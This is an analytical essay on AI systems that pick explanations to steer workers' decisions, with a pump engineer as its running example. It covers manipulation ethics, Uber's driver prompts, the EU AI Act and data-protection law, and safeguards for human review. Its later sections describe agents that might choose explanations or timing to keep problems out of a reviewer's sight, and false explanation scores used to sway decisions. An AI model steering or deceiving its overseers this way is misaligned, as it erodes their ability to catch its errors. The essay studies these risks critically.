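The comparison is imperfect, since the push harms the rival and a helpful nudge should benefit its target, but it exposes a gap in the argument. The statements on the pump screen have to appear in some order, but that order doesn't have to be fitted to this engineer's weaknesses. The software could rank the statements by how much each contributes to the estimate and use that rule for everyone.

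A defender could answer that keeping this order is also a choice if the plant knows it leads the engineer into mistakes. That is a good reason to change the screen, but not to hide from her why it changed.

The designer may also misjudge what is good for her, for instance by counting correct decisions when lost hours matter more, or by mistaking justified caution for a bias. A nudge can also suppress useful knowledge. If the engineer saw that her colleague had fitted the coupling badly, a screen designed to overcome her doubts about the vibration would push her to discount the best evidence available.

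The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a different objection in 2010. They argued that a nudge can reduce a person's autonomy, meaning her control over her own evaluation and deliberation, even if she keeps all her options and makes a good choice. If the engineer stops the pump because of how the risk was worded, her action partly reflects the designer's tactics rather than her own assessment. If she is given reasons to stop, she can assess them herself.

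Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, so a benefit to the engineer doesn't settle whether the plant may manipulate her. Many think there is a presumption against manipulation that stronger considerations can outweigh. On a common version of this view, the plant should still prefer an honest method if one works as well. By that standard, Li and Yin's false scores would be hard to defend until someone had tried showing people the combined answer openly.

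### Nudges and boosts

A system can also try to make the engineer better at deciding, which behavioural scientists call a boost. According to Franklin, boosts build knowledge and skills that can last and carry over to other decisions. Examples include teaching people to calculate the expected value of a gamble and presenting statistics in a way that avoids framing effects. A boost works only if people know about it and want to improve. It relies on better skills leading to good choices and doesn't guide people towards a particular decision.

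The screen might nudge the engineer by putting the temperature first, or boost her by teaching her how to tell a failing bearing from a badly aligned coupling, a skill that would also help her when the system is down.

Franklin proposes that explanations of single predictions are closer to nudges because they give people a little relevant information when they have to decide. He considers counterfactual explanations and explanations of the whole model closer to boosts because they can teach people which factors matter and when the AI is likely to err.

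This proposal is theoretical, and the type of explanation may matter less than how people use it. Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment suggests that an explanation of one case can teach some people something if they still have to work out the answer themselves. A counterfactual explanation can also steer people, as when a bank chooses which change to mention to a rejected applicant.

Franklin also proposes testing whether an explanation builds people's skill or only improves their performance while they use it. Four groups of doctors would look for pneumonia on X-rays: one without AI, one with AI alone, one with AI and an explanation of each prediction, and one with AI and an explanation of the whole model. Two weeks later, they would repeat the task without AI. If they did as well as before, Franklin would take this as a sign that they had become more capable.

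That comparison needs a measure of each doctor's skill beforehand, because a doctor who ignored the AI would also do equally well both times without having learned anything. A larger improvement in unaided accuracy than in the group without AI, measured from before the training to two weeks after it, would be better evidence of a boost.

Boosts take time, and the engineer may not want a lesson when an alarm goes off at three in the morning. A lesson can also be wrong or one-sided. If the system taught her that new couplings never affect vibration, she would apply that mistake to every pump. But she and her colleagues can check an open lesson against their own experience, which they can't do with a hidden change in the order of the readings.

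### Disclosure and consent

People can consent to a nudge only if they know about it, and a nudge may still work after it is disclosed. In a 2015 experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people completed a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had default choices, and the researchers told participants about them either before they completed the form or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices.

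In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment that used a default to increase contributions toward cutting carbon emissions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, some its purpose, and some both. None of this information significantly changed the default's effect.

These results may not carry over to explanations. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they take it as advice, and both reasons remain after they learn the default's purpose. An engineer who learns that the screen leaves out contrary readings can look for them. The stock-picking experiment by Rahman and colleagues is closer to the pump example, since tailored arguments changed more rankings even though participants noticed the tailoring. But nobody told them how the AI chose those arguments, so the experiment didn't test full disclosure.

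If a nudge works equally well when disclosed, a designer can't defend secrecy as necessary for the nudge to work. But disclosure is then a weak protection, because the engineer may know about an influence and still be unable to resist it. On Susser and colleagues' account, a fully disclosed nudge isn't manipulation, even if it affects her just as much. On Klenk's account it still could be, because a designer can disclose a method that gives her no reasons.

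To consent meaningfully, the engineer would therefore need to know that the software uses her past decisions to choose what she sees, and what its objective is. A notice that the screen is personalised is not enough. Agreeing to get help with making correct decisions does not mean she agreed to be steered towards fewer stops. She would also need a way to see what the screen left out and to switch the personalisation off.

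Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what influence they want and, afterwards, whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval afterwards is weak evidence on its own, because the steering may have produced it. Franklin points out that pushing people's behaviour in one direction can change their preferences over time.

An engineer might ask for some kinds of steering. If she knows she blames new couplings too readily, she could ask the software to show the temperature first whenever she has just fitted one. The screen would then support a decision she made in advance, and she could cancel the arrangement if it stopped helping.

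Consenting to false explanations is harder. If the engineer knows that "82 percent" means 62, she can convert the figure back, and the exaggeration no longer corrects her judgement. If she agrees only that some figures may be false, she won't know which ones to believe. Either way, her consent means little if she can't refuse without risking her job.

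## Employers, workers and the law

The engineer's employer decides what the screen is for. It also keeps the log of her past decisions and can judge her unfavourably for turning off the personalisation. Someone who turns off a personalised news feed loses a little convenience, but an engineer who turns off personalised advice may have to explain the next breakdown to a manager who thinks she refused help.

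Many firms use software to assign, monitor, evaluate or reward people's work, which researchers call algorithmic management. In a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, managers reported at least one such tool at 90 percent of American firms, 79 percent of firms in four European countries and 40 percent of Japanese firms. Some of these tools only plan shifts, so the figures don't show how many firms use software to steer their staff.

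A response model uses a log of an engineer's responses to predict which statement will persuade her. Her employer could also use the log to rank her against her colleagues by how often she overrides the system. If she suspects this, she may accept recommendations she doubts, and the model will wrongly count its explanations as persuasive.

### Steering for the task and steering for the employer

Some steering helps employees do work that they and their employers both want done well. In a trial that Christopher Manz and colleagues published in 2020, a machine-learning model estimated which cancer patients were likely to die within six months. The researchers sent 78 clinicians in Pennsylvania weekly emails comparing how often they and their peers had talked with patients about their wishes for care. The clinicians also received text reminders and a list of high-risk patients with upcoming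 appointments. Conversations took place at 15.2 percent of encounters with high-risk patients, up from 3.6 percent. Clinicians might resent being compared with their peers, but the emails encouraged conversations that good care already required.

Some steering serves the employer at the worker's expense, for example by getting people to work longer shifts or accept lower pay. It can look the same on a screen as steering that does not. Suppose a pump needs an inspection, and the software can word its message so that the engineer either stays late to do it or leaves it to the morning crew. The plant would lose an expected 6 hours of production if she stays and 7 if she leaves it, but staying would also take 4 unpaid hours of her evening. Software designed to minimise only lost production would steer her to stay. If it were designed to give her hours the same weight as the plant's, it would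 steer her to leave the job to the morning crew, because staying would count as a loss of 6 + 4 = 10 hours, compared with 7 for waiting.

People can disagree about how much a worker's evening is worth, but leaving it out of the system's objective sets its value at zero. The employer's gain isn't itself a sign of wrongdoing, since a hospital also saves money when it makes fewer diagnostic errors. The important questions are whether the objective counts what the worker loses and whether she would accept the trade if she knew about it.

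### Uber's prompts

The best-known case of steering workers for the employer's benefit comes from ride-hailing. In April 2017, Noam Scheiber of the New York Times described how Uber used behavioural science to influence when and how long its drivers worked. Uber treated the drivers as independent contractors, so it couldn't order them to work a shift.

A driver who tried to log off might see a message saying they were $10 short of $330 in net earnings. Below it were buttons to go offline or keep driving, with the second already highlighted. The earnings figure could be accurate, but $330 was an arbitrary goal. The message used people's attachment to goals to keep them driving. Some economists think drivers tend to stop once they reach a daily income target, although others dispute how common this is.

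The app also offered drivers their next ride before the current one had ended, much as a streaming service starts the next episode. Some male managers deceived drivers by texting them under women's names, because those texts got a better response. Uber answered, correctly, that any driver could stop work by tapping a button, but people can opt out of nearly every nudge.

Scheiber also described an experiment at Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Lyft showed one group of new drivers how much more they could earn by moving from a quiet Tuesday morning to a busy Friday night, and another group how much they were losing by not moving. The second message did more to shift drivers to busy hours, but Lyft decided not to use it.

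Loss framing doesn't always work. Wharton Magazine's *Why Uber Is Using Surprising Psychological Experiments to Motivate Its Drivers* quotes a researcher who found that it made no difference in his own experiments. In a Chinese electronics factory, Tanjim Hossain and John List found that teams were about 1 percent more productive when they could lose a provisional bonus than when they could earn the same bonus. No one has published an estimate of how many extra hours drivers worked because of Uber's messages.

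Later research has focused on pay. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used data-protection law to obtain their own records. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, and most drivers earned less per hour. Uber disputed the figures. The drivers were volunteers, so they may not represent all drivers, and the study examined their pay rather than the messages they received from the app.

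Neither investigation found that Uber estimated each driver's biases. The goal message used a driver's own earnings but relied on a tendency that the company assumed drivers share. As of October 2026, no public source documents a deployed workplace system that models individual operators' cognitive biases and uses the model to choose their explanations. X-Selector, HD-RL and similar systems ran in experiments. This is weak evidence that no such system is deployed, because companies seldom publish their internal tests, and an operator who sees only her own screen would have trouble noticing such a system.

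### Who answers for a steered error

Suppose the software shows the engineer explanation C, with the normal pressure and the new coupling, and she signs off on letting the pump run. The bearing seizes two days later. Her signature records her decision but not what the software showed her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system she only partly controlled.

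The engineer's decision is hard to call careless if a careful engineer, seeing the same screen, would also have let the pump run. But the engineer shares the blame if a careful one would have opened the vibration trend first, as the plant's own procedures require. Working conditions also matter, because an employer who allows two minutes per alarm and disciplines people for overriding the system can't easily argue that the engineer was free to investigate.

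The response model can help show how much the choice of explanation contributed to a decision. In the earlier example, it predicted that she would stop the pump 85 percent of the time after explanation A, 60 percent after B and 35 percent after C. In 100 such cases, she would let the pump run 15 times after A, 40 times after B and 65 times after C. If the cases in which she would let it run after A or B are all among those 65, showing C instead of A accounts for 50 of the 65 decisions, or 77 percent, while showing C instead of B accounts for 25, or 38 percent. A court that asks whether showing C more likely than not caused her decision would therefore get a different answer depending on whether she should have seen A or B.

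A response model's predictions may be wrong, but they are still relevant to what the employer knew. A company that runs such a model has estimated, before the accident, how much each screen would change the worker's decision, so it would struggle to say later that the effect was unforeseeable.

Resolving such arguments requires records. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, health service guidance last reviewed in 2023, reports a proposal to keep the clinician's first assessment, the AI's prediction and the final decision. Investigators or a court could then examine all three after a serious error. For a system that steers, they would also need the explanations it could have shown and the objective it used to choose among them. Without these, the file would contain a sensible recommendation, three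 true statements and the engineer's signature, but no evidence of how the system chose those statements.

Suppliers may also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer, and a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose. The directive would help a patient harmed by a steered diagnosis but not the plant, because only individuals can claim and damage to property used solely for business doesn't count. The plant would have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the cost of the pump.

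### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a short list of practices. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

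Because the harm can fall on another person, the ban could protect people whom the operator never meets. Li and Yin's harmful explanations, which led people to judge black and white defendants less fairly, would be a strong candidate for the ban if a court used them. Their helpful explanations were just as false, but the ban doesn't apply to false explanations that improve decisions and harm nobody.

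Uber's log-off message would be harder to bring under the ban. Half an hour of extra driving is rarely a significant harm, although the same message every night for a year might contribute to exhaustion or an accident. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) sees a similar gap for therapeutic chatbots. He argues that the Act covers harm that builds up over time but is unlikely to prevent harm that develops through a long series of seemingly insignificant conversations. He adds that telling users they are dealing with an AI may deepen their trust in it.

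The EU AI Act doesn't define an "informed decision", so what counts as one is also open to argument. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed that a decision is informed only if the person understands the information, the information is accurate, nobody is manipulating them and they understand the AI's influence on them. By that standard, the engineer can't make an informed decision if the software hides how it chooses what she sees, even if every statement it shows her is true.

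The second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. A draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 included vulnerabilities due to "known or predicted personality traits". Franklin and colleagues wanted to protect all psychological traits, including how strongly a person responds to nudges. The final law lists only age, disability and a specific social or economic situation, so exploiting the engineer's tendency to anchor doesn't break this rule. A platform that found out which drivers were behind on their rent and aimed its prompts at them might break it, if the prompts caused significant harm.

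Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted a year later that no authority had announced any enforcement. It said the bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025, when the law's penalty provisions took effect. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) instead gives 2 August 2026, when the authorities' main powers of investigation took effect.

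The Commission's report also considers dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure people into choices. It concludes that the existing bans cover the most harmful ones and that two other laws may cover others: the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers from businesses, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services such as social networks and marketplaces. Neither law was written for workers using systems that their employers installed.

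### Is a cognitive bias an emotion?

The Act also prohibits using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons.

The Act doesn't define emotion, but its preamble gives examples such as anger, sadness, embarrassment and satisfaction, which a person feels at a particular time. Anchoring is a pattern across many decisions, and the engineer may feel nothing while anchoring. Loss aversion is closer to an emotion, because its usual definition refers to what people feel. Even so, an estimate of how much more production she would give up to avoid a loss measures a trade-off and doesn't show what she felt on any given day.

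Whether the ban applies also depends on the type of data a system uses. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the definition to it. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also stresses that only systems using biometric data count. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines give faces, voices and keystrokes as examples of biometric data.

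The table applies these rules to the pump.

| What the software infers | Evidence it uses | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer gives too much weight to the system's figure | Logged decisions | No |
| False alarms have made her angry | The content of her chat messages | Probably not, because text isn't biometric data |
| False alarms have made her angry | The rhythm of her typing | Yes, unless an exception applies |
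| She is tired | Eyelid movements | No, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| She is about to reject the recommendation | Mouse movements | Unclear, because the definition includes intentions but the ban mentions only emotions |

Inferring a cognitive bias from a decision log is therefore not inferring an emotion under the Act. This seems odd, because software that infers anger from the way a worker types is illegal even if nobody acts on it, while software that has learned which statement will change her mind falls outside the ban. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding. So a court could still decide that the ban covers emotions inferred from text, but it would have to stretch the word "emotions" much further to include a bias.

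An assistant that talks with the engineer might learn that she accepts recommendations more readily when she sounds anxious, and choose its replies accordingly. If it detects the anxiety from her voice, the ban applies. The safety exception wouldn't automatically cover the assistant, because the Commission reads that exception narrowly and doesn't accept general monitoring of stress at work. An employer would need to show that detecting anxiety was necessary to protect someone's life or health.

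### Automation bias and the high-risk rules

The AI Act names one cognitive bias, automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

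A screen designed to increase agreement works against the purpose of Article 14, because it uses the tendency that the engineer is supposed to watch for. But the article doesn't forbid steering, and a supplier could argue that it needs a response model to identify who relies on the system too much. Article 26 also doesn't clearly require the employer to reveal the system's objective, so a notice could say that an AI system will be in use without saying that it chooses explanations to reduce stops.

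These duties have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

It is less clear whether either date matters for the pump. Software that gives advice about bearings counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. Under the amendment's narrower definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes software meant only to assist users or optimise performance. A tool sold to reduce downtime would probably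 not qualify, unless a missed fault could, for example, overheat a reactor.

Even then, a pump is machinery, and the amendment moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must copy include Article 14 but not Article 26. The automation-bias duty should therefore apply to AI safety components in machinery, but the new requirements won't extend the duty to inform workers to them.

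The response model may be a high-risk system for a different reason. Annex III covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to assign tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A model that only chooses explanations might not meet this description, but it would if the plant also used its estimates in appraisals. The supplier couldn't then claim the exemption for systems that pose little risk, because that exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people. A plant that repurposes a maintenance tool for appraisals may also take on the duties of a provider.

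The European Commission reports that several organisations asked it to extend the rules on critical infrastructure to cover systems that keep the infrastructure reliable, as well as safety components. It decided to first monitor the area and collect evidence of harm.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date also get relief, because the high-risk duties apply to them only once their design changes significantly. A plant that installs an adaptive screen in November 2027 could keep using it under the old rules. It is unclear whether a response model that keeps learning from each engineer counts as a significant design change.

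The amendment also softened a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment also allows companies to process sensitive data for "bias detection", but this refers to skewed or discriminatory results from AI systems and does not permit an employer to study the engineer's biases.

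### Data protection

The AI Act mostly does not regulate estimates of a person's biases, so data-protection law matters more. Fitting a response model to one engineer counts as profiling under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, including their performance at work, reliability and behaviour.

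The engineer's employer needs a legal basis to process her data, and consent will rarely be enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer. Most plants would instead claim a legitimate interest, such as preventing breakdowns. They would have to show that the processing is necessary for that purpose and that the engineer's interests don't outweigh their own. If showing everyone the readings in the same sensible order prevents as many breakdowns as a personalised order, the profile isn't necessary.

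This legal basis gives her the right to object. If she does, the employer must stop processing her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. She can also ask for a copy of her data and have inaccurate data corrected. If her profile labels her as anchored, the employer may be unable to show that the label is accurate, because an anchored engineer and a cautious one can leave the same log. It could avoid some of this difficulty by storing only predictions of her responses, without claiming to explain them.

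The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This rule could matter to a patient or a loan applicant, but it has little bearing on an engineer's decision to stop a pump, which isn't about the engineer. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the bank draws strongly on it. An applicant might use the same reasoning to argue that a bank employee's signature was a formality if software had selected what the employee saw in order to get that signature. No court seems to have ruled on that argument.

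Workers can also bargain as a group. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor staff behaviour or performance, so the plant would have to negotiate the adaptive screen with the council before introducing it. The council can ask for the screen's objective in writing and can refuse with less risk than a single engineer can, though individual engineers don't get a veto.

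### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone further for people who work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers companies such as Uber that organise work through automated systems. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". The data does not have to be biometric, so the rule is broader than the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions. A platform that inferred from a driver's messages that she was anxious about money would break the directive.

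Whether the rule covers a cognitive bias depends on the word "state". A driver's eagerness to reach a target tonight is a psychological state, but a general tendency to work towards targets looks more like a trait. A court could read the rule broadly because its purpose is to protect workers' mental privacy, or narrowly because lawmakers could have written "traits" and didn't. A model that predicts a driver's response from past choices would be the hardest case, since it may combine states and traits without separating them.

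Platforms will also have to explain their automated systems to workers, including the main factors behind decisions, and have people evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years. They may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their physical or mental health. This last rule fits the log-off message better than anything in the AI Act because it does not require deception or a distorted decision. However, it protects only people the law treats as employees, while the rule on psychological data also covers the self-employed.

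None of this helps the pump engineer, because she works for a chemical company, which isn't a digital labour platform even if its software monitors her as closely as a platform's would.

### Texas and Illinois

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act, and state legislators have taken different approaches. A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. Its heading refers to the manipulation of human behaviour, but it requires intent, whereas the EU's ban also covers systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. An AI system that persuades an engineer to work a double shift would almost certainly be legal under the Texas law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies first get 60 days to correct a violation.

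Illinois amended its civil-rights law to bar employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI in any of these areas. Suppose a scheduling assistant learned that women at a plant gave in more easily to a second request, and used this to get them to accept more night shifts. The law could apply even if nobody had intended the result. If the assistant pressed every employee equally hard, there would be no discrimination. The employer would probably not have to disclose software that chose only which pump readings to show.

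## Keeping human review independent

Laws such as the AI Act rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. A system that chooses explanations to influence its reviewers can make them worse at catching its mistakes, while review may still appear to be going well in the records.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose 80 percent of the system's recommendations are right. The engineer reviews each one, approving 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, she approves 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones:

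chance that an approved recommendation is right = 72 / (72 + 6) = 92 percent

The reviewer's approval has raised the chance that a recommendation is right from 80 to 92 percent. The plant then installs software that picks the most persuasive explanation for each case, and she starts approving 95 percent of the right recommendations and 85 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, she now approves 76 right ones and 17 wrong ones, so an approved recommendation is right 76 / 93 = 82 percent of the time. She approves 93 recommendations in 100 instead of 78, but her approval now raises the chance that a recommendation is right by only two percentage points.

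Her decisions also get worse. Before the change, she approved 72 right recommendations and rejected 14 wrong ones, for 86 correct decisions. Now she approves 76 right ones and rejects 3 wrong ones, for 79 correct decisions, one fewer than if the plant had followed every recommendation without a reviewer.

An approval multiplies the odds that a recommendation is right by the ratio of the approval rate for right recommendations to the rate for wrong ones. That ratio was 90 / 30 = 3 before the change and 95 / 85 = 1.1 after it. If a second engineer with the original rates judged the same cases independently, two approvals would raise the odds from 4 to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, or a probability of 97 percent. If both engineers saw persuasive explanations, two approvals would raise the probability to only 83 percent, or less if the same screen misled them about the same pumps.

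The engineer could have changed in two ways. She may need less evidence before she says yes, or she may have become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, separate these with signal detection theory, which calls the amount of evidence a person requires the criterion and their ability to tell the cases apart the sensitivity:

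sensitivity = Z(approval rate for right ones) − Z(approval rate for wrong ones)

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. The engineer's sensitivity falls from 1.8 to 0.6. If she had lowered her criterion without losing sensitivity, she would have approved 44 percent of the wrong recommendations while approving 95 percent of the right ones, and 90 percent of her approvals would still have been correct. Most of the damage therefore comes from her reduced ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

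Similar comparisons are possible with real reviewers. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed data on clinicians who judged possible melanomas with and without AI. With AI support and no explanations, they scored 0.084 higher than clinicians alone but 0.021 lower than the AI alone. Clinicians who saw explanations did no better, scoring 0.033 lower than the AI. The 0.021 gap could be due to chance, but a hospital that compared clinicians only with their own unaided performance would have missed it.

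### How review wears out

Human review can also weaken when nobody is trying to steer the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person for permission along the way. At the plant, an agent might diagnose the pump, order a bearing, book a crew and reschedule production, asking the engineer for approval before each step. To review these requests properly, she has to remember the whole plan, judge every step as an expert and keep up with material the agent produces faster than she can read. People who receive many such requests tend to stop reading them closely, which developers call approval fatigue.

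The agent also does the diagnosing that used to keep the reviewer in practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and her co-authors conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also warn that training on approval could make this worse, because a tired reviewer who approves fluent summaries without checking them teaches the agent to write more of them. A response model would let the agent predict what she is unlikely to inspect, and the agent might then choose its explanations or timing to keep problems out of her sight.

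This is a position paper, not an experiment, and some of its evidence is software developers' own accounts of losing concentration. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by arguing that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly a maintenance engineer would lose her skills.

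The argument helps in choosing safeguards. Some safeguards, such as prompts to think harder, depend on the engineer's attention when she decides. Others, such as rotating staff, regular work without AI and audits of past decisions, still work when she is tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several.

### Judging first

The simplest safeguard is to hide the recommendation until the engineer has recorded her own judgement. She then can't anchor on the system's figure, and the plant has a record of her unaided judgement, which the pump log lacks. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, which prompt people to think analytically at the moment of decision. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

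Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI found that ingredient 75 percent of the time and explained its suggested replacements. In one forcing design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click to see it. The ordinary designs showed everything at once.

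| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. They made no difference to overall accuracy, so participants seem to have rejected more of the right suggestions too. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a pause.

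The researchers report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in how much they liked and trusted the designs were not significant. There was clearer evidence that the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a similar mismatch in an earlier experiment, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. People noticed the AI's errors more often when its explanations consisted of similar examples, but they preferred explanations that listed the ingredients it had recognised. If a plant let its engineers vote on a safeguard, they might therefore choose a weak one.

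The benefits may also be uneven. When the AI was wrong, scores on the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, rose from 2 to 11 percent among people with a high need for cognition. Among people with a low need for cognition, they rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant change. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

In a randomised trial with 70 American physicians, those who answered cases on their own before seeing an AI's analysis did no better than those who could use the AI from the start. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the physicians difficult cases based on real patients and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. The physicians who answered first scored 75 percent at first and 82 percent after they read the AI's analysis and could revise, while those who started with the AI scored 85 percent.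 The 3-point difference was not significant, but the group that started with the AI did 8.9 points better on final diagnoses and next steps (p = 0.026).

Judging first may still be useful as a check. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the paper's results (90 percent in its abstract), so following it was usually a good idea. The trial included no planted errors, so it couldn't measure whether physicians who had committed to an answer were better at spotting bad advice.

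The study's transcripts also suggested that the AI often echoed the answers physicians pasted into the chat with the case, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a prompt in which the AI asks clinicians, before it starts, whether they want to share their assessment. At the pump, the software should keep the engineer's first judgement sealed until it has fixed both the recommendation and the explanation. Otherwise a response model could use her answer to choose the explanation most likely to change it.

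If a first judgement takes three minutes, the engineer would spend ten hours a year on 200 recommendations. An agent that asked for approval 50 times a day would take up two and a half hours of her day, so the plant would have to reserve the method for the most important decisions.

A plant could also hide the recommendation only when the system's confidence in it is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on hospital clinicians from nine American states, who judged three cases alone and six with either all of the AI's predictions or only some. Withholding predictions reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives. An engineer could similarly miss a fault if she took a blank screen to mean that the pump was fine.

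### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, would remove the AI's recommendation. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller likens most explainable AI to Bluster and proposes "evaluative AI", which would resemble Prudence.

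At the pump, the engineer would choose a hypothesis, such as a failing bearing, a misaligned coupling or a faulty sensor, and the screen would list the readings for and against it. The system would give no verdict, so she couldn't follow it blindly. Miller intends this approach for important, infrequent decisions where people have time to explore. Stopping a pump for four hours might qualify, but routine lubrication wouldn't.

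Benk and Miller ran an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a certain theme was present. Some worked without AI, and the rest had help from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Of those with help, some saw only a recommendation, some saw a recommendation and an explanation, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

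Accuracy was about the same in every group, but recommendations lowered people's criterion, the amount of evidence they wanted before saying that a theme was present. The criterion fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when the AI also explained the recommendation. With evidence alone it fell by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but didn't prevent the shift.

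Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. It was not necessarily harmful in this task, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (a criterion of 1.16, where zero is neutral), and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. The shift matters more for review, because if a screen can change how much evidence the engineer requires without changing her overall accuracy, a plant that measures only accuracy won't detect the change.

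Participants who saw evidence without a recommendation also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

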